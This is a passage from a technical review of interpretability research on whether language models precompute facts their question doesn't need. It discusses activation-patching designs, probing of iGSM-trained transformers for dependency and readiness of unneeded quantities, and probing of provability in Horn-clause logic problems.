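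The question may act partly as a pointer. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) gives models facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", and describes how changing the question moves the last token's state to an "address" for the relevant fact. That work covers stated facts. If derived facts had addresses too, a question about E could lead straight to a stored result, and the last token's state alone would not reveal the other stored results. Similarly, in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) could decode the contents of the box in question from the last token's state, but not the contents of every box.

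### Patching an unneeded fact and then asking about it

A more direct test would be to alter the model's stored state for an unneeded fact and then ask about that fact. Suppose that A is 3, D is A plus 3 and E is twice D, so D is 6 and E is 12. The model reads these premises along with those for C. The researcher replaces the state just after E's premise with the corresponding state from a second prompt, then asks for E. Because the question comes after the premises, the original state is the same as it would be if the question were about C, which doesn't require E.

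A single donor would give an ambiguous result. Suppose the donor has A as 5, D as 8 and E as 16. If the model answers 16 after the patch, the patched state could have held either E's value or a copy of A from which the model computed E on demand. Telling these apart requires a second donor that reaches the same E by a different route, with A as 1, D as 4 and E as four times D, which is again 16.

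| What the model takes from the patched state | Answer with A = 5 donor | Answer with A = 1 donor |
|---|---|---|
| E's value | 16 | 12 |
| only A or D | 16 | 8 |
| nothing | 12 | 12 |

The 8 arises because the model would take A or D from the donor but still double D, as the original prompt requires. Answers of 16 and 12 would be good but not conclusive evidence that the model had precomputed E, because the state might hold copies of both A and the multiplier. The patch should therefore also leave those copies in place, as Shalev Merin's clamp does. Answers of 16 and 8 would indicate that the model computes E on demand, at least in the last step. If the answer stayed at 12 with both donors, the model might have stored E elsewhere, or stored it in the patched state but recomputed it when asked. Asking about C after each patch would check that the patch had not disturbed the rest of the problem.

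*When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont et al., 2026) used a control like the A = 1 donor. Its model followed chains of relations between entities, using facts stored in its weights. Patching in a different intermediate entity redirected the later entities and the answer. When the donor reached the same entity through a different relation and the remaining relations matched, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases. The patch therefore carried the entity and not the route to it, but the paper patched only entities that the answer needed.

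Li came closest to the proposed test in pretrained models. In one experiment, a customer-service prompt stated an account's role and a rule barring one role from refunds. Changing only the role named in the rule reversed the correct decision. Li then patched the cache for one version of the prompt with entries from the other. Replacing only the changed word's entry had almost no effect, but replacing the entries after it reversed the model's decision almost completely. Even when the patched entries contradicted the account's actual role, the model's decision matched those entries.

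Those later entries could include copies of the changed word, the same problem Shalev Merin found with digits. Li also patched a single direction that separates the two decisions. The direction was averaged over both account roles so that neither word alone determines it. Patching it in Llama-3.1-8B recovered 22–23% of the effect, compared with 1% for a random direction, so at least part of what the model stored was a combination of the rule and the role.

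Li's experiment with linked facts suggests that the model does some of this work before it sees the request. One line named the setting that governs a decision, and another gave that setting's value. Li had Llama-3.1-8B process these lines separately from the request, then inserted the stored entries into the prompt. The model's decisions matched those from an ordinary run in 76% of cases when it had processed the two lines together, but in only 46% when it had processed them apart. In a test on Mistral-7B, separating two unrelated facts caused a drop of only 4 percentage points. Llama seems to have linked the two lines while reading them, and often failed to make the link later.

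The decision depended on the conclusion in all of these experiments, and Li did not vary the request. A researcher could test for unneeded facts by putting two rules in the same prompt, one about refunds and one about cancellations. The researcher would patch the stored conclusion about cancellations, then ask about refunds in one run and cancellations in another. None of the studies described here has run this test or the arithmetic version.

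## Models trained on grade-school math work out which quantities are needed

To test whether a model derives unneeded facts, researchers need problems for which they know exactly which facts are needed. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that generates such problems in the style of grade-school math. They trained small transformers on these problems alone, then probed the models for several properties of each quantity. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) presented a shorter version under the same title at the ICLR conference. It includes the results on written solutions but omits the details of the probing.

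### Problems with a known set of needed quantities

The dataset, iGSM, imitates GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems. The program first draws a dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to those that require it. It then writes a sentence for each stated quantity, such as "The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 17", and shuffles the sentences. The question comes last in one version of the data and first in another.

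One of the published examples asks how many backpacks Central High has.

| Quantity | How to obtain it | Value | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School daypacks per dance studio | stated | 17 | yes |
| Messenger backpacks per film studio | stated | 13 | yes |
| Film studios at Central High | sum of the two above | 7 | yes |
| School daypacks per film studio | 12 more than messenger backpacks per film studio plus film studios at Central High | 9 | yes |
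| Backpacks per film studio | daypacks plus messenger backpacks | 22 | yes |
| Backpacks at Central High (the query) | film studios times backpacks per film studio | 16 | yes |
| Film studios at Riverview High | 5 times the sum of backpacks per film studio and daypacks per dance studio | 11 | no |
| Dance studios at Riverview High | sum of four quantities, including backpacks at Central High | 14 | no |

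The values look odd because all arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. So 17 plus 13 is 7, not 30. This keeps the numbers small, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from faulty reasoning than faulty arithmetic.

No sentence in the problem defines the number of backpacks per film studio or at Central High. The model has to use the fact that daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks, which it can learn only from many problems. Both unneeded quantities follow from the premises, and one depends on the answer.

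Each training problem comes with a written solution that computes every needed quantity and no others, each after the quantities it depends on. Ye and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations in this solution. They trained one set of models on medium problems, with up to 15 operations, and tested them on problems with up to 23. They trained another set on hard problems, with up to 21 operations, and tested them on problems with up to 32.

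Ye and colleagues' main model has 12 layers and follows the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They count a solution as correct only if every step is correct. They report that when the query came last, the medium model solved 99.1% of problems with 15 operations, 91.8% with 20 and 76.8% with 23. It had never seen problems as long as those with 20 or 23 operations.

### Writing only the needed steps

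Suppose a problem defines X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the task is to find Y. A solver can compute everything, which gives X = 5, E = 8 and Y = 7. The shortest solution leaves out E. Ye and colleagues call the first approach level 0 and the second level 1.

The models almost always wrote level-1 solutions. The average number of unneeded quantities in a correct solution was 0.00 in nearly every test and never more than 0.01, even on problems longer than those in training.

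Ye and colleagues also kept each problem's text but replaced the query with one about another randomly chosen quantity. With the new queries, the average rose to between 0.01 and 0.16 on medium problems and between 0.06 and 0.44 on hard ones. The models still left out most of what they could have computed, but less reliably than with the original queries.

Writing the shortest solution takes some planning. A solution starts from the stated numbers and ends with the queried quantity, so the model has to choose its first step based on what the query will require. After writing X = 5, it could compute either E or Y, and the query is the only reason to choose Y.

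In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models by the same recipe and found that the original test problems contain little for a model to leave out. Of the problems with 15 operations, 37.8% had no unneeded quantities, as did 60.0% of those with 23. They therefore generated larger problems, which typically contained 6 to 11 sentences that weren't needed to answer the question. Only 0.4–1.3% of the correct solutions to these included an unneeded quantity, so the result holds when there is more to leave out.

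However, the preference for short solutions comes from the training data. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that compute every quantity, it did the same. Problems with 15 operations stated an average of 2.66 unneeded quantities, and the model wrote 2.45 of them per solution. Transformers evidently have no built-in tendency toward short solutions. But a model that has learned to imitate short solutions must still determine which quantities each new problem requires.

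The levels describe only what the model writes. A model that writes X = 5 and Y = 7 might also have computed E = 8 internally.

### Asking the model about a named quantity

To see how the models choose their steps, Ye and colleagues needed a probe that worked for any quantity in any problem. An ordinary probe detects one fixed property, such as whether D is provable, but the quantities in iGSM change from problem to problem and have about 100,000 possible names. The researchers therefore put the name of the quantity being probed into the model's input.

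The probe cuts the text off at the point of interest and appends the quantity's name between special start and end markers. The trained model processes this input with its weights frozen, and a linear classifier predicts the property from the last layer's state at the end marker.

The model was not trained on the markers or on a bare name in that position, so the method also trains a small change to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. These vectors have 768 dimensions, but the change can move them only along combinations of eight directions, which limits how much the probe can learn by itself. Ye and colleagues call the method V-probing, for "variable", and describe it as nearly linear.

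They probed for six properties. The last column of the table below gives the correct answers for E in the earlier example, when the query is Y and the solution so far consists of X = 5.

| Property | What the probe predicts | Where the text stops | Correct answer for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | whether the answer requires the quantity | before the solution | no |
| Dependency | whether one quantity depends on another, directly or through others | after the premises, before a query that comes last | yes, on X |
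| Known | whether the solution has already computed it | before any step of the solution | no |
| Value | its value, if the solution has computed it | before any step | none yet |
| Readiness | whether the next step could compute it | before any step | yes |
| Readiness and need | whether it is both ready and needed | before any step | no |

The correct label for the value property is "none yet" until the solution has computed the quantity. A level-1 solution never computes E, so the correct label for E stays "none yet" to the end. These labels therefore don't train the probe to detect whether the model has computed E's value, 8, without writing it.

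Ye and colleagues compared the results with two baselines. One applies the same procedure to a transformer with random weights, to check how much the probe can learn without the trained model. The other always gives the more common answer. This is hard to beat for some properties, because always answering "no" is right in 83% of cases for dependency and 92% for readiness and need.

They therefore also scored "yes" and "no" cases separately. In medium problems with the query last, the probe for whether a quantity was both ready and needed got at least 99.1% of the "no" cases right at both 15 and 23 operations. It got 99.3% of the "yes" cases right at 15 operations and 93.4% at 23, so it was doing much more than guessing "no".

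### Needed quantities before the first step

The probe for whether a quantity is needed reads the model's internal state after the premises and the query but before the solution. It was highly accurate on the original queries, especially when the query came before the premises.

| Problems | Operations | Query last | Query first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 15 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 23 | 94.7% | 99.2% |
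| Hard | 21 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Hard | 32 | 95.5% | 99.3% |

The gap between query-first and query-last accuracy was wider with re-asked queries. On hard problems, accuracy was 89.6–92.0% with the query last and 96.1–97.2% with the query first. The causal mask may explain this gap. It prevents the model from using the query at earlier positions, so when the query comes last, only a few positions remain for relating the premises to it.

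Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has identified all the needed quantities before it writes anything. In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, Davis (2024) accepts that the models write the shortest solutions but argues that the finding about advance knowledge adds nothing, because a model could not reliably write such solutions without computing the entire solution beforehand.

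The written solutions alone do not show that a model has information about every needed quantity at the start, because it could also choose one step at a time. To start with X, it has to find that Y requires X, but it does not have to work out what else Y requires or the value of Y. The probe results do suggest that information about every needed quantity is available at the start. They are less conclusive than they look, though, because the probe names the quantity, and the model may work out whether it is needed only at that point.

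#### From the query outward, layer by layer

Ye and colleagues also applied the probe for need to each layer of a 20-layer model. They grouped the needed quantities by their distance from the query, which ranged from one to eight steps. In the school problem, the number of film studios at Central High and the number of backpacks per film studio are one step from the query, and the other three needed quantities are two steps away.

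Early layers identified needed quantities close to the query, but only deeper layers did well on those farther away. Backward selection would produce this pattern, since each round marks whatever the already marked quantities require. Ye and colleagues interpret it this way, but caution that a single layer may cover more than one step.

The pattern could also arise if the model worked out the dependencies among all the quantities while reading the premises, then used the query to look up the relevant ones. Dependencies that run through many steps would probably take more layers to establish, so distant quantities would still appear in later layers.

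With either method, depth should matter more than width, and it did. On hard problems with 32 operations and the question at the end, a model with 4 layers and 1,920-dimensional states solved 27.3%, while a model about half its size, with 20 layers and 576-dimensional states, solved 87.4%. Ye and colleagues expect that a model would need less depth if its training solutions also wrote out the backward planning.

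### Wrong judgments and wrong steps

If the model chooses its steps using an internal representation of which quantities are needed, errors in that representation should show up in its solutions. Ye and colleagues tested this on re-asked queries, where correct solutions more often contain unneeded steps. For each unneeded quantity the model wrote, they checked what the probe had predicted about it before the solution began.

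Many unneeded steps can be predicted before the model writes its first word. Of the unneeded quantities that the models wrote, the probe had wrongly classified 51–83% as needed, depending on the type of problem. Its error rate across all quantities in the same tests was only about 2–10%. On medium problems with 15 operations and the query last, for example, the models wrote 332 unneeded quantities, and the probe had misclassified 227 of them.

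These figures show how many superfluous steps followed a wrong judgment, but not how many wrong judgments were followed by a superfluous step. They also don't show that the judgment caused the step. Ye and colleagues trained both the model and the probe on problems with the original queries. If quantities that the original query required tend to look alike, the probe could have learned to recognize them independently of the model, and would then make the same mistakes as the model when the query changed. A better test of causation would be to patch the state that the probe reads and see whether the superfluous step disappears.

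The evidence on incorrect solutions is weaker. Ye and colleagues looked at the first wrong step in each one, where the model typically tried to compute a quantity that was not ready. They attribute these errors mainly to the model internally misjudging whether a quantity is ready, or whether it is both ready and needed. The readiness probe was wrong at 24–43% of these steps, compared with 1–2% overall. In most cases, though, it correctly predicted that the quantity was not ready, and the model wrote the step anyway. The probe for both readiness and need was wrong in 41–59% of cases, so such misjudgments preceded only about half of the errors.

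When Ye and colleagues gave simplified iGSM problems to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models from 2024, the models made similar mistakes. They wrote unneeded quantities or tried to compute quantities that depended on values they had not yet computed. The researchers could not access the models' internal states, so it is unknown whether the mistakes had the same cause. Davis doubts that any findings from iGSM apply to large language models, because the sentences in its problems all follow a few templates and make little sense as English. The templates make it possible to know exactly which quantities are needed, but Davis's objection is a good reason not to assume that a model trained on ordinary text plans in the same way.

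### Steps left over from the original query

Puduppully and colleagues found out which unneeded quantities the models write when the query changes. One of their problems concerns manatees in a salt marsh. Its original query asks how many organs the marsh contains, and the solution has five steps:

1. ilea (part of the intestine) per manatee: 18
2. manatees in the marsh: 3 more than that, or 21
3. salivary glands per manatee: the same number, 21
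4. organs per manatee: 18 plus 21, or 16 modulo 23
5. organs in the marsh: 21 times 16, or 14 modulo 23

The problem also mentions walruses in an estuary, which play no role.

If the new query asks for the salivary glands per manatee, the solution can stop after the third step. In cases like this, the model tends to compute the two organ totals as well, but almost never the walruses. Across all the re-asked problems, 89–97% of the unneeded quantities the model wrote were part of the original query's solution, although only 18–28% of the available unneeded quantities were.

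The new prompt never mentions the original query, so the model must have learned to recognize the chain of quantities that a training problem would ask about. Puduppully and colleagues argue that a model could write short solutions just by computing toward the end of this chain, without working out what the query requires. They say that no other quantity depends on the queried one in any training problem, which would make the end of the chain easy to find. In the original data, however, the number of dance studios at Riverview High depends on the queried number of backpacks. Still, the program builds the needed quantities first, ending with the query, and then adds the unneeded ones, which could leave other recognizable patterns.

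The results also show that the model usually follows the new query. With re-asked queries, only 2.6–3.7% of correct solutions to ordinary problems and 9.6–9.7% of those to the larger problems contained an unneeded quantity. A model that always computed toward the original query would have included unneeded quantities far more often. The most likely explanation is that the model uses the query to select quantities but also favors those that would have been needed in training.

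### What the written steps leave out

The written solution also doesn't reliably show which quantities the model used. Puduppully and colleagues checked every step of the solutions that reached the correct answer against the dependency graph. At 15 operations, 0.5% of these solutions were invalid. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, beyond the lengths in training. The shares may be lower for the models that Ye and colleagues probed, which produced fully correct solutions to 76.8% of problems at 23 operations, compared with 39.7% for Puduppully and colleagues' models.

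In more than half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations, a reader could notice the errors only by checking the problem. Nearly all of these solutions used the wrong quantity in a step. Often the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or a later multiplication by zero removed the error. In one solution, the model added 7 to the number of cells per owl instead of the number of organs per owl, and both were zero.

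Models can also compute several steps without writing them. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model to give only the answer. It solved every problem with up to four operations, 94.4% of those with seven and 58.2% of those with ten. At 15 operations it solved 24.7%, not far above the roughly 15% it would get by always answering zero. Another model learned from solutions to unrelated problems. Its written steps had nothing to do with the problem it was given, yet it correctly answered 81.7% of problems within its training range.

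A 12-layer transformer can therefore compute a chain of several values internally when training rewards it for doing so. Computing E in the earlier example takes only two operations, well within this capacity. Training put less pressure on the models that Ye and colleagues probed to compute values internally, because it let them write out each needed value.

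## The same models also track quantities the question does not need

A model can leave a quantity out of its written solution and still keep track of it internally. Ye and colleagues tested this by scoring two of their probes, for dependency and readiness, on unneeded quantities alone, and the probes were right in more than 97% of cases. The researchers call this tracking a "level-2" skill, one level above writing only the needed steps, because the training solutions never mention unneeded quantities.

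### Dependency and readiness on unused branches

In the school problem, the solution never computes the number of film studios at Riverview High. That number is 5 times the sum of backpacks per film studio and school daypacks per dance studio, so it depends directly on both and, through the backpacks, indirectly on the number of film studios at Central High. The dependency probe has to identify both direct and indirect links.

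The film studios at Riverview High become ready once the solution has computed both of their inputs. It computes the daypacks in the first of its six steps and the backpacks in the fifth, so the correct answer to whether the film studios are ready changes from "no" to "yes" after the fifth step. The dance studios at Riverview High depend on the final answer to the math problem, so they become ready only after the last step.

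Other unneeded quantities have no connection to the solution. Each unneeded quantity the program adds to a problem has an even chance of depending only on a stated number or on other quantities added in the same way. A quantity that depends on one of those other quantities never becomes ready, because a short solution never computes its input.

The table shows the probes' accuracy on unneeded quantities in the longest problems, which have 23 operations in the medium set and 32 in the hard set.

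| Probe and correct answer | Medium, query last | Medium, query first | Hard, query last | Hard, query first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency, "yes" | 99.2% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Dependency, "no" | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Readiness, "yes" | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Readiness, "no" | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

On problems no longer than those in training, every figure was between 98.4% and 99.8%.

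The separate rows for "yes" and "no" matter because always answering "no" is right for 83% of pairs. A probe that got every "no" right but found only 40% of the real dependencies would still score about 90% overall. The "yes" rows are more informative here, since a model that had dropped the unneeded quantities could seem to do well on "no".

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model computes the dependencies between all pairs of quantities before it receives the question. When the question comes last, their dependency probe uses only the text before it, so the model has processed only the premises. They contrast this with people, who usually work backward from the question and overlook whatever it doesn't require. They know of no earlier case in which a language model picked up a useful ability that it did not need for fitting its training data, and they suggest that this is perhaps an early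 sign of where general intelligence could come from. Their ICLR slides use the result to explain the model's short solutions, since a model that has already computed all the dependencies can use them to find what the question requires.

The readiness results can't support the claim about timing, because that probe reads the state at each step of the solution, after the model has processed the query. The evidence for precomputation therefore comes from the dependency probe.

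### Dependencies without values

A model could represent every dependency in the school problem correctly without having calculated the number of film studios at Riverview High. If the problem gave 18 school daypacks per dance studio instead of 17, that number would change from 11 to 21, but every dependency would stay the same.

The study's value probe cannot show whether the model's state holds the value of an unneeded quantity, because the label for that quantity stays "none yet" throughout a short solution. Even if the state held the 11, the correct probe output would be "none yet". High accuracy on this probe shows only that the state distinguishes quantities that the solution has computed from those it hasn't.

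Readiness is closer to a value, but its labels also depend on the written solution. Suppose one unneeded quantity, F, is twice another, E. Even if the model had already worked out E internally, the correct label for F would still be "no", because E is not in the written solution. The readiness probe therefore tracks what has been written, which may differ from what the model has computed.

Ye and colleagues claim only that the model learns dependency and readiness for unneeded quantities, so the missing values limit their result but don't make it wrong. Readers could easily mistake "level 2" for exhaustive derivation, especially because their "level 0" means computing everything in writing. A model at level 2 might do much less arithmetic than one at level 0.

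A value test would need different labels: the true values of both needed and unneeded quantities. The program that generates the problems can calculate these values, so a researcher could train a probe to predict them before the solution begins. Arithmetic modulo 23 would help because large inputs do not tend to give large sums, so a probe would find it harder to estimate a result from copied inputs. The test would still need the controls for copies.

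There is little reason to expect such a probe to reach 99% too. Shalev Merin re-examined a study by Kudo and colleagues that did probe for values in pretrained models. Before the model began its written reasoning, the study's probe read an intermediate result with 51% accuracy and the final answer with 18%. Accuracy rose to 95–100% within the written reasoning. Shalev Merin's own version of the probe reached 64% and 32% before the reasoning began. These were different models and tasks, and the question needed both values, so the figures can't be used to estimate accuracy for unneeded quantities in iGSM. But they show that values can be much harder to read before a model writes them down than afterward.

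### Naming a quantity may prompt the computation

The dependency probe appends the names of two quantities to the premises. These names pass through all 12 layers of the trained network, and each layer can attend to the premises. The network could therefore find the sentence about the first quantity, follow its links and check whether they lead to the second before the classifier reads the last state. In that case, the probe would detect a dependency that the model worked out only after the names were appended.

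Training gives the model plenty of practice at working out whether one quantity depends on another. If a problem asks for the number of film studios at Riverview High, a quantity is needed exactly when that number depends on it. Asking whether A depends on B is therefore the same as asking whether B would be needed if A were the query. The probe's input also looks much like a query. When the query comes last, every training problem presents a name after the premises, and the model must then write out everything that the named quantity depends on.

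The written solutions give the model more practice at looking up a quantity's inputs, because each step names a quantity and the model must then calculate it. To tell whether a quantity is ready to be calculated, the model may need to do little more than look up that quantity's inputs and check whether the solution has computed them all.

Tests with replaced queries confirm that the model can trace a quantity's dependencies when the query names that quantity. The medium model solved 91.6% of problems with 20 operations when Ye and colleagues replaced the query with one about another random quantity, compared with 91.8% for the original queries. Some of the new queries concern quantities that the original solution would have omitted.

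#### What the untrained baseline rules out

Ye and colleagues' main safeguard is the comparison with a transformer that has random weights. It addresses the concern that the probe itself learned to solve the problem, but it does not show whether the trained model computes the map in advance or works out the relevant part only when given a name. The random network would fail in either case, because it has neither a stored map nor a procedure for tracing links from a name. Ye and colleagues could fairly reply that the model needs no question, since the text contains none at that point, but the appended names supply the same information that a question would.

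In a follow-up about learning from mistakes, Ye and colleagues (2024) report a result that fits on-demand computation well. When the model had begun a step for a quantity that was not ready, they read its state just after it wrote the quantity's name. The readiness probe correctly classified the quantity as not ready in about 60% of these cases. They describe the model as often "realizing" its mistake at this point and call the pattern "regretful".

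This may explain why, in the original study, the model often wrote a wrong step even though the readiness probe had correctly indicated that the quantity was not ready. The model may have worked out that the quantity was not ready only after it had chosen the step and the name was in its input. The probe would have prompted the same check earlier by supplying the name. The model may also have had the information when it chose the step but not used it to pick the next word. A probe that supplies the name cannot distinguish these explanations.

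Another comparison raises doubts about whether the model relies on a finished map to produce its short solutions. If it did, it could find what a re-asked query needs by looking up that quantity's dependencies, and the probe for need should be about as accurate as the one for dependency. With the query last, the dependency probe was right in at least 98.5% of both "yes" and "no" cases on re-asked problems, while the probe for need was right in only about 90–96%. Training may account for some of this gap, because the probe for need was trained only on original queries and the dependency probe on randomly chosen pairs.

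#### Probing the stored states alone

A better test of precomputation would run the network on the premises with no name or query after them. A researcher could save the states at the premise positions and train a simple classifier on them. To tell the classifier which two quantities to judge, the researcher could give it either the states at the ends of their two sentences or encodings of the two names that the network produced without seeing the premises.

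The causal mask limits which states can contain a dependency. The school problem's first sentence defines the film studios at Riverview High, and its second defines the school daypacks per film studio. Only the two together show that the film studios at Riverview High depend on those at Central High, so the state at the end of the first sentence can't contain this dependency, but later states can. Quantities such as backpacks per film studio have no sentence of their own, so the classifier would need another way to refer to them.

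If the classifier found indirect dependencies for unneeded quantities in these states, the model would have combined premises before any name or question prompted it to, provided the classifier was too simple to trace the links itself from copies of the sentences. Checking this would require comparing it with a classifier trained on just such copies. This finding would show that the model had already worked out which quantities depend on which, but not that it had computed their values. If the classifier found no such dependencies, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might spread them over many positions or store them in a form the classifier can't read.

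*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026), a later paper, adds other kinds of controls. It probes pretrained models for the structure of a problem's dependency graph, including how deep a statement lies in it and how far apart two statements are. On GSM8K problems, its main probe on Qwen3-14B outperformed baselines that used only the statement itself or an unordered list of words, and shuffling the labels nearly eliminated the signal. The baselines did slightly better on GSM8K than on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, probably because surface wording reveals more in GSM8K. These controls show how much a probe can infer from the wording, but they do not by themselves establish when the model worked out a dependency. For programming problems, the paper derives the graph from a reference solution, so the graph is unlikely to include many branches that the solution does not use.

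### Whether training already rewards the skill

Ye and colleagues call the skill unnecessary because the training solutions compute only needed quantities, and a model could write all of them without knowing every dependency between quantities. In the one direct reply to the study, Davis objects that this misdescribes the training. Davis argues that the model learns to predict the next token, not to solve math problems as such, and that knowing the dependencies probably helps with prediction. Davis compares the finding to the familiar one that language models learn which words go together, and considers it neither surprising nor new. Davis did not examine the probing method or explain how the dependencies would help with prediction.

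One possible reason is the order of the text. When the query comes last, the model processes all the premises before the query specifies a quantity, and then only the query's few tokens remain before the solution begins. Working out dependencies while processing the premises would leave less to compute at that point. The query may be partly predictable, since Ye and colleagues' program builds each problem around it, but computing dependencies for several possible queries would still be useful when the model can't predict the exact one.

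Putting the query first tests this explanation, because the model then has the query from the start. The dependency probe did only slightly worse on unneeded quantities in this version, but it should have done much worse if uncertainty about the query were the only reason to track them. The share of real dependencies that the probe missed rose from 0.8% with the query last to 2.2% with the query first on medium problems with 23 operations, and from 0.8% to 1.2% on hard problems with 32 operations. Results for the "no" cases barely changed.

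The model did not seem to concentrate on the relevant part of the problem either. With the query first, the probe found 98.1% of all dependencies in the longest medium problems and 97.8% of those for unneeded quantities. In the longest hard problems, the figures were 99.1% and 98.8%. These results are the strongest evidence in Ye and colleagues' data against the objection about query order. They also make the on-demand explanation a little less natural, since the query never comes after the premises for these models. Names do appear there in the written solutions, but each step requires only the named quantity's direct inputs.

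#### Reasons to keep track when the query is known

Even when the question comes first, a model can't immediately determine which premises matter, because the program shuffles them. If the question is about backpacks at Central High and the next sentence is about film studios at Riverview High, a later sentence could still make the backpacks depend on those film studios. The model has to retain that sentence's content until it has read enough to rule this out. This is a reason to store the direct links for every quantity, but not to work out all the indirect ones.

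The premises give the model a reason to work out indirect links. The training text joins whole problems and their solutions together. If training rewards correct predictions throughout this text, as is usual for language models, the model also learns to predict the premises. No quantity in iGSM can depend on itself, even through other quantities, so each sentence limits which dependencies can appear in later ones.

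For example, the first two sentences of the school problem together imply that the number of film studios at Riverview High depends on the number at Central High. The third sentence defines the number at Central High and cannot mention the number at Riverview High, because each would then depend on the other. A model that has combined the first two sentences can rule out that continuation and predict the third sentence slightly better. The question does not need the excluded quantity, and the benefit is the same whether the question comes first or last.

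Nobody knows how much this improves prediction, or whether it is why the models learned the skill. A researcher could find out by training a model to predict only the solution text, with the premises given as input. If the dependency results for unneeded quantities were still as high when the query came first, that would make a much stronger case that the skill goes beyond what training rewards. If they fell, Davis's objection would have a concrete mechanism.

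Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who carried out the original study with Ye and colleagues, introduced a synthetic task called Brevo in a 2025 paper on model architecture. The model reads links between up to 110 items, then the name of one item, and must list everything that item depends on, starting with the items that depend on nothing else. Allen-Zhu cites the original study for a narrower finding, that a model must work out the entire order before it writes the first token of the answer.

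That deadline falls after the query. Training on this task also rewards tracing dependencies from any named item, so a model that learns to do so has not gone beyond its training data. The answer should contain only the items that the named one depends on, and the task does not require the model to work out the order of the others.

### What the result establishes

The level-2 result shows that a model trained only on the shortest solutions can still distinguish real from false dependencies for the quantities it leaves out, and can identify when those quantities would be ready to compute. It can do this even on problems longer than any in training, and when the query comes before the premises. The model therefore keeps the premises of an unused branch, and the ability to connect them, even after it can determine that the answer does not require them. This counts against the simplest account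 of the short solutions, in which the model works backward from the query and retains only what the answer needs.

The probes recover which quantities an unneeded quantity depends on and whether its inputs already appear in the text, but not its value. It is unclear whether the model builds a map of these dependencies while reading or traces each one when a quantity's name prompts it. No one appears to have independently repeated the probing of unneeded quantities.

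## Whether every provable statement can be decoded in rule-based problems

Vompa and Tammet probed directly for each statement's value, which in logic problems is whether the statement is provable. Unlike Ye and colleagues, they appended no names and read only the states of tokens already in the prompt, so their probe could not have caused the model to work out a statement's value on demand.

### Random problems and layered problems

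Vompa and Tammet built their problems from Horn clauses. In the form they use, a Horn clause is a rule with exactly one conclusion and one or more conditions joined by "and", such as "if the power is on and the switch is closed, then the lamp is lit". A rule that concluded "the lamp is lit or the fuse has blown" would not qualify. Because each rule has a single definite conclusion, forward chaining never has to consider alternative cases, and a logic solver can list every provable statement to compare with the probe's output.

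The problems come from two generators that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023. One of them, Rule-Priority, picks a set of statements, then randomly draws the facts, the query and up to four times as many rules as statements.

The other generator, Label-Priority, produces layered problems. It sorts the statements into levels and labels each statement true or false. The true statements in the first level become the stated facts. Every statement above that level gets a rule whose conditions come from the previous level and have the same label as the statement. The generator then adds distractor rules that never make a false statement provable. About half of the statements in a layered problem are therefore provable.

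The models trained only on random problems, with up to 30 statements and a depth of up to 6. Depth is the round in which forward chaining reaches the query or, if the query is unprovable, runs out of new facts. Layered problems tested whether the models had learned deduction or only the statistics of random problems. Some test problems had up to 60 statements and a depth of up to 12.

### One problem statement, two outputs

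For each training problem, the model learned to produce both a direct answer and a written forward-chaining derivation. The attention mask let both outputs attend to the problem statement but not to each other, so the model could not copy its answer from the derivation. The hidden states of the problem statement had to support both outputs. Vompa and Tammet call this training signal the corrective objective.

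These models attend in both directions within the problem statement, which ends with the query. They could therefore use the query to ignore an unneeded branch while reading the premises, unlike the math models with the query last.

Training also did not reward these models for predicting the problem statement, so the benefit of predicting the remaining premises can't explain their results, though it may explain why the math models tracked unneeded quantities.

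### Reading provability without training a classifier

When the model answers directly, it compares its final state with two vectors, one for "provable" and one for "unprovable", and outputs the label that matches better. Vompa and Tammet made the same comparison at every layer for every token of the problem statement.

States in earlier layers may hold the same information in a different orientation, so they first rotate each layer's states into the orientation of the last layer. If H contains the states at one layer and H* those at the last layer, they look for the rotation R (which may include a reflection) that minimizes

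‖HR − H*‖

This is known as Procrustes alignment. They then normalize the rotated state and multiply it by the two output vectors, which gives a score p for "provable" and a score u for "unprovable". The probe's confidence that the statement is provable is

eᵖ / (eᵖ + eᵘ)

Finding the rotation R requires a sample of the model's states but no labels saying which statements are provable. Without labels, the probe can't learn to infer D from copies of the premises. The rotation also does not carry out a deduction of its own, because it preserves all lengths and angles.

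The probe detects D only if the model encodes D's provability in the same way as its answer to the query. It would miss conclusions about other statements if the model stored them in another form.

The probe could also pick up a guess that the model makes by counting the rules that conclude each statement. In the original random problems, the number of rules that conclude the query had a correlation of 0.49 with whether it was provable. Vompa and Tammet ran their main probing test on layered problems, where the correlation was only 0.09, so this shortcut would not help much.

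### What improves with more layers

The models answered more accurately as Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers from 8 to 128. The table gives accuracy on layered problems with up to 30 statements.

| Layers | Direct answer, depth up to 6 | Written derivation, depth up to 6 | Direct answer, depth 7–12 | Written derivation, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
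| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

On problems within the training depth, the probe's F1 score also rose with the number of layers. Vompa and Tammet plot the scores but do not list them. They conclude that the provability of intermediate steps becomes increasingly apparent across the whole problem statement, which they interpret as a trace of forward chaining.

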